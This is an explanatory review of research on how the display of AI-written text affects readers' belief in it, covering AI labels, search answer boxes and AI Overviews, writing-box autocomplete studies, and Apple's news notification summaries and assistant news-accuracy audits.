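# How the way AI output is displayed changes how much readers believe it

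## What interface framing is and how its effect on belief is measured

Text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now reaches people through chat windows, search engines, phone notifications and news sites. Interface framing is everything about how that text appears on the screen, as opposed to what it says: its position and format, the name and logo beside it, any label or warning, and the links around it. Researchers were studying how page design affects the credibility of news well before chatbots existed, and they now use the same methods to test whether the display of AI output changes a reader's credence, meaning how probable the reader thinks a claim is.

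An AI-written sentence such as "People who have already had shingles can still benefit from the vaccine" can be displayed in several ways. In a chat window, it appears as the reply to the reader's own question, with no publisher's name and often a small permanent notice that the assistant can make mistakes. On a search page, it appears in a summary above the links, under the search company's brand, and the reader may not have wanted an AI answer. In a phone alert, it appears next to a newspaper's logo, with nothing around it to check it against. On a news site, it is one line of a long article, with a note at the end that an AI wrote the text.

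The sentence is equally true in all four places, but they differ in who appears to vouch for it, whether the reader asked for it, whether the reader knows that a machine wrote it, and how much work it takes to check. The deployer, the organisation that decides how a model's output reaches readers, chose each of those features. (EU law uses the word "deployer" more narrowly.)

### The basic experiment

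Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers display the same text in two or more ways, randomly assign each participant to one version, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the display.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested an AI label on 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with a sentence attributing it to ChatGPT and a small round "AI" icon. Those readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. They were also slightly less interested in learning more about the policy,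 but their support for it did not detectably change.

Studies use different rating scales, so researchers often convert effects to standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely participants' answers spread. A shift of 0.2 SD would move a reader from the 50th percentile of participants to roughly the 58th.

### Outcomes that come apart

Questionnaires can't measure belief directly, so researchers use several proxies, including perceived accuracy and attitude shift. Perceived accuracy is a reader's rating of how accurate a text is, usually on a scale of four to seven points. Attitude shift is how much the reader's own view of the issue changes. Wang and colleagues changed readers' accuracy ratings but not their views, possibly because opinions on a policy rest on older political leanings that one article barely affects. By contrast, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) found in *AI summaries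 in online search influence users' attitudes* that a summary's place on a search page changed attitudes without changing trust in the summary, so measuring trust alone would have missed the effect.

Sharing intention is how likely readers say they are to pass something on. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) measured it on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely). Participants were far worse at separating true headlines from false ones when asked about sharing than when asked about accuracy. According to *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022), a headline's fit with the reader's party predicts willingness to share it better than its truth does. A label that lowers perceived accuracy may therefore have little effect on sharing. Part of the gap between sharing and accuracy answers may come from the wording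 of the question. In *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* (2024), participants' sharing answers better distinguished true from false when the instructions asked them to respond to claims to the best of their knowledge than when they were asked to consider stories. The same change of wording made no difference to answers about accuracy.

Reliance is whether people act on what the system tells them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates it from trust, which is an attitude. A person can distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it and never check. The goal is calibrated reliance, which many papers call appropriate reliance and which means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and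 colleagues, 2025) likewise treats overreliance as behavior, such as accepting code with a security hole, regardless of how people feel about the tool.

To measure reliance, experimenters have participants answer a question alone, show them the AI's answer, and let them revise their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines two scores based on this procedure. Relative AI reliance is how often participants switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they started out right and the AI is wrong. Someone who accepts every AI answer scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance. If the AI is usually right, that person will also do well on the task overall, so overall performance is a poor measure of whether participants are judging the advice.

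Improving these scores has proved hard. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies with objective measures and counted seven in which the researchers' intervention improved calibrated reliance, five in which it worsened it and six with no clear effect. Scoring is also harder with language models because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a model's answer can be partly right or can concern a matter of taste or ethics, and then there is no agreed answer to score the reader against.

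### Discernment

Each outcome described so far can go up or down without readers getting any better at telling true from false. Discernment measures that ability. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false items.

Suppose readers give true statements an average credence of 60 out of 100 and false ones 40. A website tries a blanket label, which makes readers warier of every statement, and a targeted label, which makes them warier mostly of the false ones. The numbers below are invented.

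| | No label | Blanket label | Targeted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in true items | 60 | 55 | 59 |
| Belief in false items | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Discernment | 20 | 20 | 34 |
| Average error if half the items are true | 40 | 40 | 33 |
| Average error if nine in ten are true | 40 | 44 | 39.4 |

If participants saw only the false items, both labels would appear to work. Including true items shows that the blanket label did not improve discernment. The bottom two rows give the average distance between belief and the right answer (100 for a true item, 0 for a false one), which depends on the mix of true and false items readers usually see. Guay and colleagues stress that true news is far more common than false news on social media. When nine in ten items are true, the blanket label makes readers' beliefs less accurate on average than no label, and the targeted label improves accuracy only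 slightly.

Two groups with equal discernment can also make opposite mistakes. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, imagine one group that accepts 50% of true news and 20% of false news, and another that accepts 80% and 50%. Both have a discernment score of 30 percentage points, but the first group errs mostly by doubting true news and the second by believing false news. Pfänder and Altay therefore also calculate scepticism bias by subtracting the error on false news from the error on true news. Guay and colleagues similarly advise researchers to report results for true and false items separately, as well as the difference between them.

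Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants. On average, people told true news from false fairly well (a gap of 1.12 SD), and they erred slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Studies that showed headlines with a picture and an introductory line, as on Facebook, found more scepticism than studies that showed bare headlines, but no detectable difference in discernment. This matches the blanket-label pattern, but the studies may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the format caused the extra scepticism.

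The difference of averages also has a technical flaw. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) shows that the difference changes with how people use the rating scale. For example, after moving from Canada to Britain, Higham lowered the average mark given to essays from about 70% to about 62% to suit local custom, not because any essay seemed worse. In a simulation with a seven-point scale, the researchers held constant how true each item seemed to the raters, yet discernment measured as a difference of averages rose from 1.00 to 2.18 when the simulated raters gave mostly 1s and 7s instead of using the whole scale.

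Their remedy comes from signal detection theory, which separates how true an item seems from how high a rating it receives. They recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly picked true item gets a higher rating than a randomly picked false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Across the simulated rating habits, the area changed by only 0.019.

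The choice of measure has changed conclusions about Bad News, a browser game meant to train players against misinformation. Several studies had credited the game with protecting people from fake headlines. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports that a reanalysis with the curve-based measure found, in all but two cases, that players had become more sceptical of both true and fake headlines and no better at telling them apart. One of the exceptions was a study in India that had used different headlines before and after the game without swapping the two sets for some participants. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar study with 150 Indian participants, swapped the sets, and found no improvement.

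Many experiments on AI displays, including that of Wang and colleagues, show each participant a single text, so they cannot measure discernment. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes a small experiment that tried to. Its 81 participants rated true and fabricated research summaries from 0 to 10 under three displays: no disclosure, a "Made with AI" banner, and a visual gauge of how well sourced the text was. Having participants rate both kinds of summary is the right idea, but under the banner, the true summaries were about silk and matcha and the only fabricated one was about quantum science, so a difference between their ratings could be due to topic.

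### How far a display should move belief

Some text deserves less belief, so a display that lowers belief isn't necessarily bad. A good display changes belief only as far as it provides evidence about whether the text is true. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change that the evidence justifies.

Let a reader start with a credence of 30% in some claim. An AI system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, whichever answer is right, affirms the claim. If the claim is true, the chance of that affirmation was 0.9; if it is false, the chance was 0.1. The new credence is

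(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%.

Had the system been right only 60% of the time, the same affirmation would have justified a credence of just 39%.

If the company puts every answer at the top of the page, right or wrong, the position is not evidence that an answer is correct, and the credence should stay at 79%. Any rise above that comes from the layout alone. If the company instead checks answers first and puts 80% of the correct ones but only 40% of the wrong ones at the top, a correct answer is twice as likely as a wrong one to appear there. Top position then doubles the odds that an answer is correct, and the credence should rise to about 89%. For an answer that doesn't reach the top, the credence should fall to about 56%, because wrong answers miss the top more often than correct ones.

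The calculation also shows that discernment does not measure whether readers' overall level of belief matches the source's accuracy. Suppose a newspaper's staff-written claims are right 90% of the time and its AI-written claims are right 80% of the time. A reader who assumed that staff wrote an article and then learns that an AI wrote it should lower their confidence in each claim from 90% to 80%, whether the claim is true or false. The reader is then better informed, even though discernment among the labelled articles has not changed. Whether the lower ratings that Wang and colleagues measured were a mistake therefore depends on how accurate AI-written news is compared with what readers had assumed, which their experiment did not examine. A display should be judged both on whether it helps readers tell true claims from false ones and on whether any general rise or fall in belief matches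 the source's accuracy.

### Why the display might matter

Psychologists have several accounts of why people depart from this standard. The heuristic-systematic model holds that people sometimes weigh arguments carefully and at other times save effort by relying on simple cues. Xu and colleagues suggest that a summary is such a cue for a hurried reader because it offers a ready-made conclusion. Two narrower effects concern order. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information when making a judgement, and primacy is the tendency to remember best what came first. Under either effect, text at the top of a page should carry extra weight.

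S. Shyam Sundar's MAIN model, published in 2008, sorts the cues that technology supplies into four groups: modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each can trigger a rule of thumb about credibility. One such rule, the "machine heuristic", is the assumption that machines are objective and precise, so their output is probably right. Interface research supports the model's broad idea, according to *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), a study of synthetic video, which reports repeated findings that modality, visual clarity and agency influence quick judgements of credibility.

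In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for the opposite tendency, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms the human alternative. Wang and colleagues note that this is most likely when past errors are fresh in mind and the task calls for subjective judgement.

Together, the machine heuristic and algorithm aversion can explain almost any result, because a rise in belief under an "AI" label can be attributed to trust in machines and a fall to aversion to them. An explanation is useful only if it predicts results in advance, and these two have a mixed record. Wang and colleagues expected that telling people beforehand about AI's growing role in news would strengthen the label's effect on perceived accuracy, but it weakened the effect. They suspect that some of the distrust came from unfamiliarity, but say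 their experiment could not separate the possible causes.

### Limits of the experiments

Much of this research recruits from online panels such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whose members sign up to take surveys for money. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within the panel, but people outside it may react differently. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their sample from postal addresses, at greater cost.

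Participants typically see one page once, so we learn little about how readers respond to their hundredth AI summary or to a label they have stopped noticing. The page is often a static image, so readers who would have checked a source can't open the links. Pfänder and Altay also observe that asking people to rate accuracy makes them think about accuracy, which they may not do while scrolling. The choice of headlines affects the results too. Most of the studies they pooled took false headlines from fact-checking sites, but three papers that collected fresh headlines automatically found that readers were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and leaned towards believing too much.

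What people say they would share is a usable but rough guide to what they do share. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, compared what 993 survey participants said they would share with what Twitter users had shared, and found a correlation of 0.44 across headlines. A headline that 20 percentage points more participants were willing to share had about ten times as many shares on Twitter. Mosleh and colleagues did not check whether individual participants shared what they said they would, and they warn that something that changes people's stated intentions in a survey might not change what they share on the platform. This warning applies to every experiment that tests a label by asking people whether they would share.

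Testing displays on live platforms would answer some of these doubts, but platform owners seldom give outside researchers access. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, propose using open networks such as Bluesky, where independent researchers can change the app, the feed or the moderation labels that consenting users see. On a live network, however, users reply to and repost one another, so a warning shown to one group can affect what the other group reads. This makes the comparison between randomly assigned groups less reliable.

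## Where the output appears: search summaries, side panels and writing boxes

In 2014, Google began showing a box above some search results with a single answer to the query, often with a link for more information. Google calls this box a featured snippet. In 2024, it introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that appear at the top of many results pages. Other products put AI text in a panel beside the page a person is reading, or inside the message they are writing.

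### Rankings and answer boxes

In experiments published in 2015, undecided voters moved towards a candidate when a search engine ranked pages favouring that candidate higher, with shifts of as much as 80% in some demographic groups. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, then tested what an answer box adds. They gave American participants neutral biographies of two candidates in an Australian election, asked how they would vote, and let them search for up to 15 minutes on an imitation of Google. Their main measure is the percentage increase in the number of participants backing the favoured candidate. If 50 out of 100 participants backed that candidate at first, a shift of 40% would bring the number to 70.

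Biased rankings alone produced a shift of 44.1%. Adding a box with the same bias raised it to 48.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the results alternated evenly between the candidates, a biased box produced a shift of 38.6%. On an 11-point scale of voting preference, though, these participants moved by only 0.26 SD, and their ratings of the candidates' likeability and trustworthiness did not detectably favour either one. The boxes were also blunt ("Julia Gillard is the better candidate"), and the participants knew almost nothing about either politician. In a third experiment, participants asked questions of an imitation of Amazon's Alexa, which answered aloud. One biased answer produced a shift of 43.8%, and six with the same bias produced 65.8%.

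Votes have no right answer, so these experiments can't show whether a box makes people better or worse informed. *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) used medical questions instead, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag, and took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence. The 96 British participants each saw four results pages. One page had ten ordinary results. The others had a boxed snippet at the top that gave a correct answer, a wrong answer, or the opposite of the answer the participant had given beforehand.

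After participants saw a correct snippet, the share with the right answer rose from 60.4% to 75.0%. After a wrong one, it fell from 62.5% to 32.3%. Participants became more confident on every page, including the one with the wrong snippet. The test statistic reported for the fall (225.73) is larger than paired answers from 96 people can produce, so the analysis seems to have counted each answer ten times, once for each result on the page. Even with each answer counted once, a drop from 60 correct participants to 31 is too big to be chance, but chance could explain the smaller changes on the other pages.

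Participants rated the snippets more credible than ordinary results in the same top position, with averages of 7.8 and 6.49 on an 11-point scale, so position alone does not explain the snippets' appeal. The box may have helped, but the researchers had also chosen snippet text that answered the question directly, which the ordinary results did not always do. Participants also rated wrong snippets more credible than correct ones, with averages of 8.53 and 6.83.

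A box that raises belief in whatever it contains can still leave people better informed if it is usually right. Based on how much participants' scores changed in this experiment, a snippet would have to be right about 58% of the time to do as well as a page of ordinary results. Based on their final scores, the figure is about 78%. The two figures differ because participants happened to start from different levels on different pages. No such benchmark exists for questions without a settled answer. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* that users also tended to adopt a snippet's stance and reasoning on debated topics such as school uniforms.

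### AI summaries on a results page

Xu and colleagues ran a similar test of AI summaries in April 2025, with 2,004 American adults. Each participant browsed one mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only those results. The rest also saw a summary of about 100 words, headed "AI Overview", at the top or in the middle of the page, which stressed either only benefits or only harms. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the mock results, so each one repeated one side of what the page already contained.

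Participants then rated the food or practice on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), said how likely they were to take it up, and gave their view of a related policy, such as restricting the sale of raw milk. Their average attitude was 3.43 without a summary, 3.81 after a summary of benefits and 3.05 after a summary of harms. The table shows each shift towards the summary's stance in standard deviations (SD). An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

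| | Benefit summary vs none | Harm summary vs none | Benefit summary, top vs middle | Harm summary, top vs middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25* | 0.27* | 0.10 | 0.17* |
| Intention | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Policy support | 0.04 | 0.23* | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Having a summary on the page mattered more than where it was. A summary in the middle moved the average attitude by 0.31 points (benefits) or 0.26 points (harms), and one at the top moved it by 0.46 points (benefits) or 0.51 points (harms).

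Xu and colleagues compared the effects of benefit and harm summaries directly and found no significant difference on any outcome. The data therefore do not establish that only harm summaries influence intentions and policy views, or that only they gain from the top position. The pattern of asterisks in the table, which seems to suggest both, may be partly due to chance.

The evidence for an effect of position is also fairly weak. It rests mainly on a test that combines both kinds of summary (p = 0.021), and the researchers adopted that test after registering their original plan. They chose a sample size to detect effects of 0.20 SD or more. Every effect of position in the table is smaller than that, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on intentions or policy support.

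It may have been reasonable for readers to shift their views toward the summary, even though it added no new evidence and the page itself was balanced. A reader who assumes that a summary fairly represents the results below it would take a one-sided summary to mean that most of the evidence points one way. In that case the error was in the summary, and readers could have caught it only by comparing the summary with the results. Placing the summary at the top shifted readers' views further, which is harder to defend because the researchers had assigned the position at random.

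Summaries of benefits had a larger effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who said they knew little about the topic. They also had a larger effect on people who generally trusted AI to be accurate. Familiarity with the topic made no clear difference to the effect of harm summaries. Trust in AI strengthened their effect on intentions and policy support, but not on attitudes. Top placement of benefit summaries also seemed to have a larger effect on people with low familiarity or high trust, but neither difference was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity and trust after participants had seen the page, so the page may have affected the answers.

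### Does a higher place change belief, or only what people read?

Xu and colleagues attribute the effect of position to anchoring, the tendency to give more weight to information seen first. A simpler explanation is that people read the top of a page and skip the middle. If so, position would affect belief only by changing whether people read the summary.

Figures in the paper's appendix allow a rough check of whether summaries had more effect at the top because more people read them there. Of those given a benefit summary, 78.3% noticed it and said they had read it when it was at the top, compared with 72.1% when it was in the middle. For harm summaries, the shares were 76.9% and 74.7%. If a summary affected only the people who said they had read it, and affected them all equally, the extra readers at the top would have added about 0.03 points to the effect of a benefit summary and 0.01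 points to the effect of a harm summary. The actual gaps between top and middle were 0.15 and 0.25 points.

Time on the page did not differ detectably either. When the researchers excluded the 387 people who wrongly reported whether their page contained a summary, the effect of position on attitudes remained (p = 0.033). So in this experiment, the number of people who read the summary explains little of the effect. People may still have read the summary more carefully when it came first, which total time on the page would not show.

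That leaves open why a summary persuades more at the top even when it is read just as often elsewhere. Readers may take a high position as the search engine's endorsement, since earlier research cited by Bink and colleagues found that people treat ranking as a sign of credibility. Yet participants who had read the summary in Xu and colleagues' experiment found it no more trustworthy or useful at the top than in the middle. If anchoring is responsible, the first item might also affect how readers judge what comes after it. Bink and colleagues found little sign of this in their medical experiment, where participants judged the credibility of the results on the page correctly about a third of the time, whether the snippet was right, wrong or absent. Their final answers still followed the snippet, so they seem to have taken an answer from it rather than judged the other results by it.

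A cleaner test would show every participant the same items one at a time, so that everyone reads them all, and vary only the order. A memory test afterwards would show whether primacy, the better recall of early items, plays a part.

Position probably has more influence on what people read outside the laboratory than it did in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, who told participants to browse a short page whose links did not work. When people can choose what to open, ranking affects what they choose. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023), participants who saw a balanced ranking clicked on more neutral results than those who saw a biased one, possibly because neutral results were higher on the page in the balanced ranking.

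An answer at the top can also reduce how much people read below it. In Epstein and colleagues' first experiment, adding a box cut the average number of results opened from 4.25 to 3.35. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports the same tendency for AI summaries in the browsing data of 900 American adults, and Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect on clicks in a field experiment. A reader who stops at a one-sided summary does not see the evidence against it. The static-page study could not capture this, so the small effect of position it measured may understate the effect in real searches. Xu and colleagues have since run a study with working links.

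### Side panels and browser assistants

A side panel shows AI text beside the page but separate from it. This could make the text easier to check against the page, or it could make the assistant seem like a commentator on the page. The evidence is too thin to tell which, because the most relevant experiments don't vary where the AI's text appears.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), Reddit users tried a Chrome assistant on a prepared post about COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers varied whether it performed one function or three and whether it gave a rationale for its output, then measured how intelligent, humanlike and trustworthy it seemed. Everything else, including where the assistant appeared, was the same for all participants, so the experiment can't show what difference location made.

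*Seeing to Think?* (2026) compares ways of displaying the sources behind a chatbot's answers, including a sidebar that stays visible and a panel that users must open. With the sidebar, participants often broke off from drafting to look things up. Those who opened the collapsible panel tended to read the sources more deeply. Participants found the sidebar less useful than the collapsible panel, though this gap narrowed as the number of citations grew. The display had no significant effect on trust or confidence. However, the experiment varied where the sources appeared, not where the answer appeared, and it did not measure whether participants believed the answer.

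Another kind of assistant comments critically on the page. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a browser extension that helps readers question fallacious arguments in online text. Its 18 test users became more attentive to forum comments and more cynical about them, which doesn't necessarily mean they judged the comments better. They also noticed that the extension missed some problems and got others wrong.

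### Suggestions inside the reader's own writing

Autocomplete puts AI text inside a sentence that a person is still writing. The writer has to accept, change or type past each suggestion to continue, and whatever they accept appears under their own name.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to use a page that looked like Reddit to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever a participant paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant suggested a continuation, which appeared letter by letter in grey. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key.

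Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help and took only 11.5% whole from it, which suggests that they weren't just accepting text they disagreed with to finish a paid task. The effect on what they wrote was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still 0.34 SD among those who spent four to six minutes.

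Their views also shifted, though less than their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of writers who used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Views shifted by 0.22 SD with the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD with the critical one, about as much as Xu and colleagues' summaries shifted attitudes. The comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed.

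Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose own opinion probably matched the assistant's, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it contradicted. Interviews in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), a study of people writing film reviews, help explain the difference. Writers who agreed with the system's slant did not notice it until the researchers pointed it out. One had assumed the suggestions were negative because the system knew the film was bad.

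The 2023 experiment alone can't show that the writing box was responsible. The unaided group saw no arguments from the AI, so the assistant's users may simply have learned of points they hadn't considered. To isolate the effect of placement, researchers need to give another group similar arguments in a different form.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested biased autocomplete suggestions on more than 2,500 participants in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift towards the assistant's position at nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Biased suggestions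 inside the text moved attitudes more than a static list of pre-written arguments did, which is the best evidence that a writing box adds to the persuasive effect of the arguments it delivers.

What autocomplete adds is less certain. Autocomplete differs from a list in several ways at once: suggestions arrive while the person is forming a thought, fit the sentence in progress, and keep coming. Jakesch and colleagues favour a behavioural explanation, in which people who have written an argument partly infer their beliefs from it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points to the related idea of self-persuasion, that people find arguments more convincing when they have produced or developed the arguments themselves, especially if they feel in control. It suggests testing this in experiments and does not claim to have shown the cause. The length of the suggestions may also matter. *When Stereotypes GTG*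 (2024) cites earlier work in which whole paragraphs influenced the opinions people expressed more than shorter suggestions did.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, neither warning prevented the shift in attitudes, which appeared across the political topics and among participants of all leanings. The warnings should have helped if people were swayed because they didn't notice the bias. Self-persuasion would explain why the later warning failed, since by then people had already adopted the argument as their own, but it explains the failure of the earlier one less easily.

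The answer-box experiments also give little reason to think that noticing bias protects people. When Epstein and colleagues put a biased box above balanced results, participants who reported noticing bias moved less than the rest (12.5% against 44.4%). When the box and the results shared the same bias, those who reported it moved more (76.9% against 40.7%). The experiments did not assign who would notice the bias, so the people who did may have differed from the others in ways that explain both results. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did assign their warnings, so their result is stronger evidence that a warning is not enough to offset a slanted writing assistant.

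## AI text in and around news headlines: alerts, summaries and fact-check verdicts

A phone alert can show AI text under a newspaper's name. Readers have good reason to believe an alert from a newspaper that is usually right, because its editors take responsibility for the headlines. If software has rewritten the headline, the paper's record is weaker evidence that the alert is accurate, since nobody at the paper has seen the new wording. Showing the paper's logo without disclosing the rewriting leads readers to extend their trust in the paper to the software's wording.

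Readers seem to judge AI text partly by the news brands it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% when it cited a source the respondent completely trusted, about 25% when they felt neutral about the source, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. The survey was done for AOP, a publishers' trade body with an interest in showing that AI companies need its members. It also didn't assign brands to answers at random, so part of the pattern may come from some people being more trusting of both news brands and AI.

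### Apple's summaries of news alerts

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the UK in December 2024. One feature combined several notifications from an app into one short alert. Within days, an alert under the BBC's name listed three items, starting with "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, which gave readers little reason to doubt the first. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* describes a similar alert from November, in which "Netanyahu arrested" appeared under the New York Times' name. The newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest.

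An icon marked these alerts as summaries, but they otherwise looked like messages from the publisher's own app. Publishers could not opt out, and TidBITS's *When Are Summaries Valuable* (2025) objected that Apple was attributing to other people things they had not said.

The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January, after more false alerts had appeared. On 3 January, summaries of BBC notifications wrongly announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship and made a false claim about the private life of the tennis player Rafael Nadal, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025). Apple promised an update to make clearer when software had written a summary, but said it did not plan to suspend the feature, according to Silicon UK's *Apple To Update AI After False Headlines Reported*. Press groups said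 a clearer label was not enough.

A summary of Washington Post alerts then contained another error. In mid-January, Apple switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn. Other apps kept the summaries, which now appeared in italics, and MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) notes that Apple also added a warning about errors to the settings screen.

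Apple brought back news summaries with iOS 26 in September 2025 and changed how they are displayed. Users who switch them on see a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." No other category of app carries such a warning, according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. Each summarised news alert appears in italics with a permanent line reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". The first time such an alert appears, the phone also prompts the user to either continue summarising that app's notifications or turn the feature off, as 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* shows.

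The permanent line corrects a mistaken belief about who wrote the alert. Like any blanket label, it appears on every summary, so it can't help readers spot the false ones. To find those, readers have to open the original, which the summary is meant to save them from doing.

A month after the release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* found no reports of scandals. It described a drop from about one wrong summary a week to none, but this was one person's experience. Apple also seems to have improved the underlying model, so fewer complaints would not show that the new display changed what readers believe. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* tested the model more systematically, on 900 social scenarios. In 15% of them, the summary contained an association that the original did not. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the rate for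 ordinary headlines could be much lower.

### What assistants get wrong, and who gets the blame

Chatbots often name news organisations as the source of their answers, though they don't display those answers as a publisher's alerts. In February 2025, the BBC published a study in which its journalists checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 news questions. They found significant issues in 51% of the answers, according to Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025).

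The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 shared questions, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports significant issues in 45% of these answers. For the BBC alone, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds.

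A "significant issue" need not be a false statement. An answer with correct facts and no source could count as one. The breakdown is more useful for judging the risk to readers:

| Share of answers with a significant issue | |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotes | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Any of the five criteria | 45% |

Sourcing problems matter here because citing a trusted outlet can make an answer seem more credible even when the source doesn't support it. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a Radio France segment as evidence without mentioning that it was satire, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants, so the overall figure depends heavily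 on Gemini.

The raters were journalists judging how other companies used journalism, and their employers want regulators to act. Each question also began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, and the request may have led the assistant to credit more claims to the wrong source.

These figures also describe assistants as they were in mid-2025. The EBU was still using them in July 2026, when one of its officials complained that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quotes the complaint and reports that 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news.

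Chatbots did better in a newer test. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but AI summaries above search results did worse. This doesn't contradict the EBU's results, because rejecting a false premise is a different skill from crediting each claim to the right source. It does suggest that readers who have learned to trust a chatbot shouldn't extend that trust to a summary at the top of a search page.

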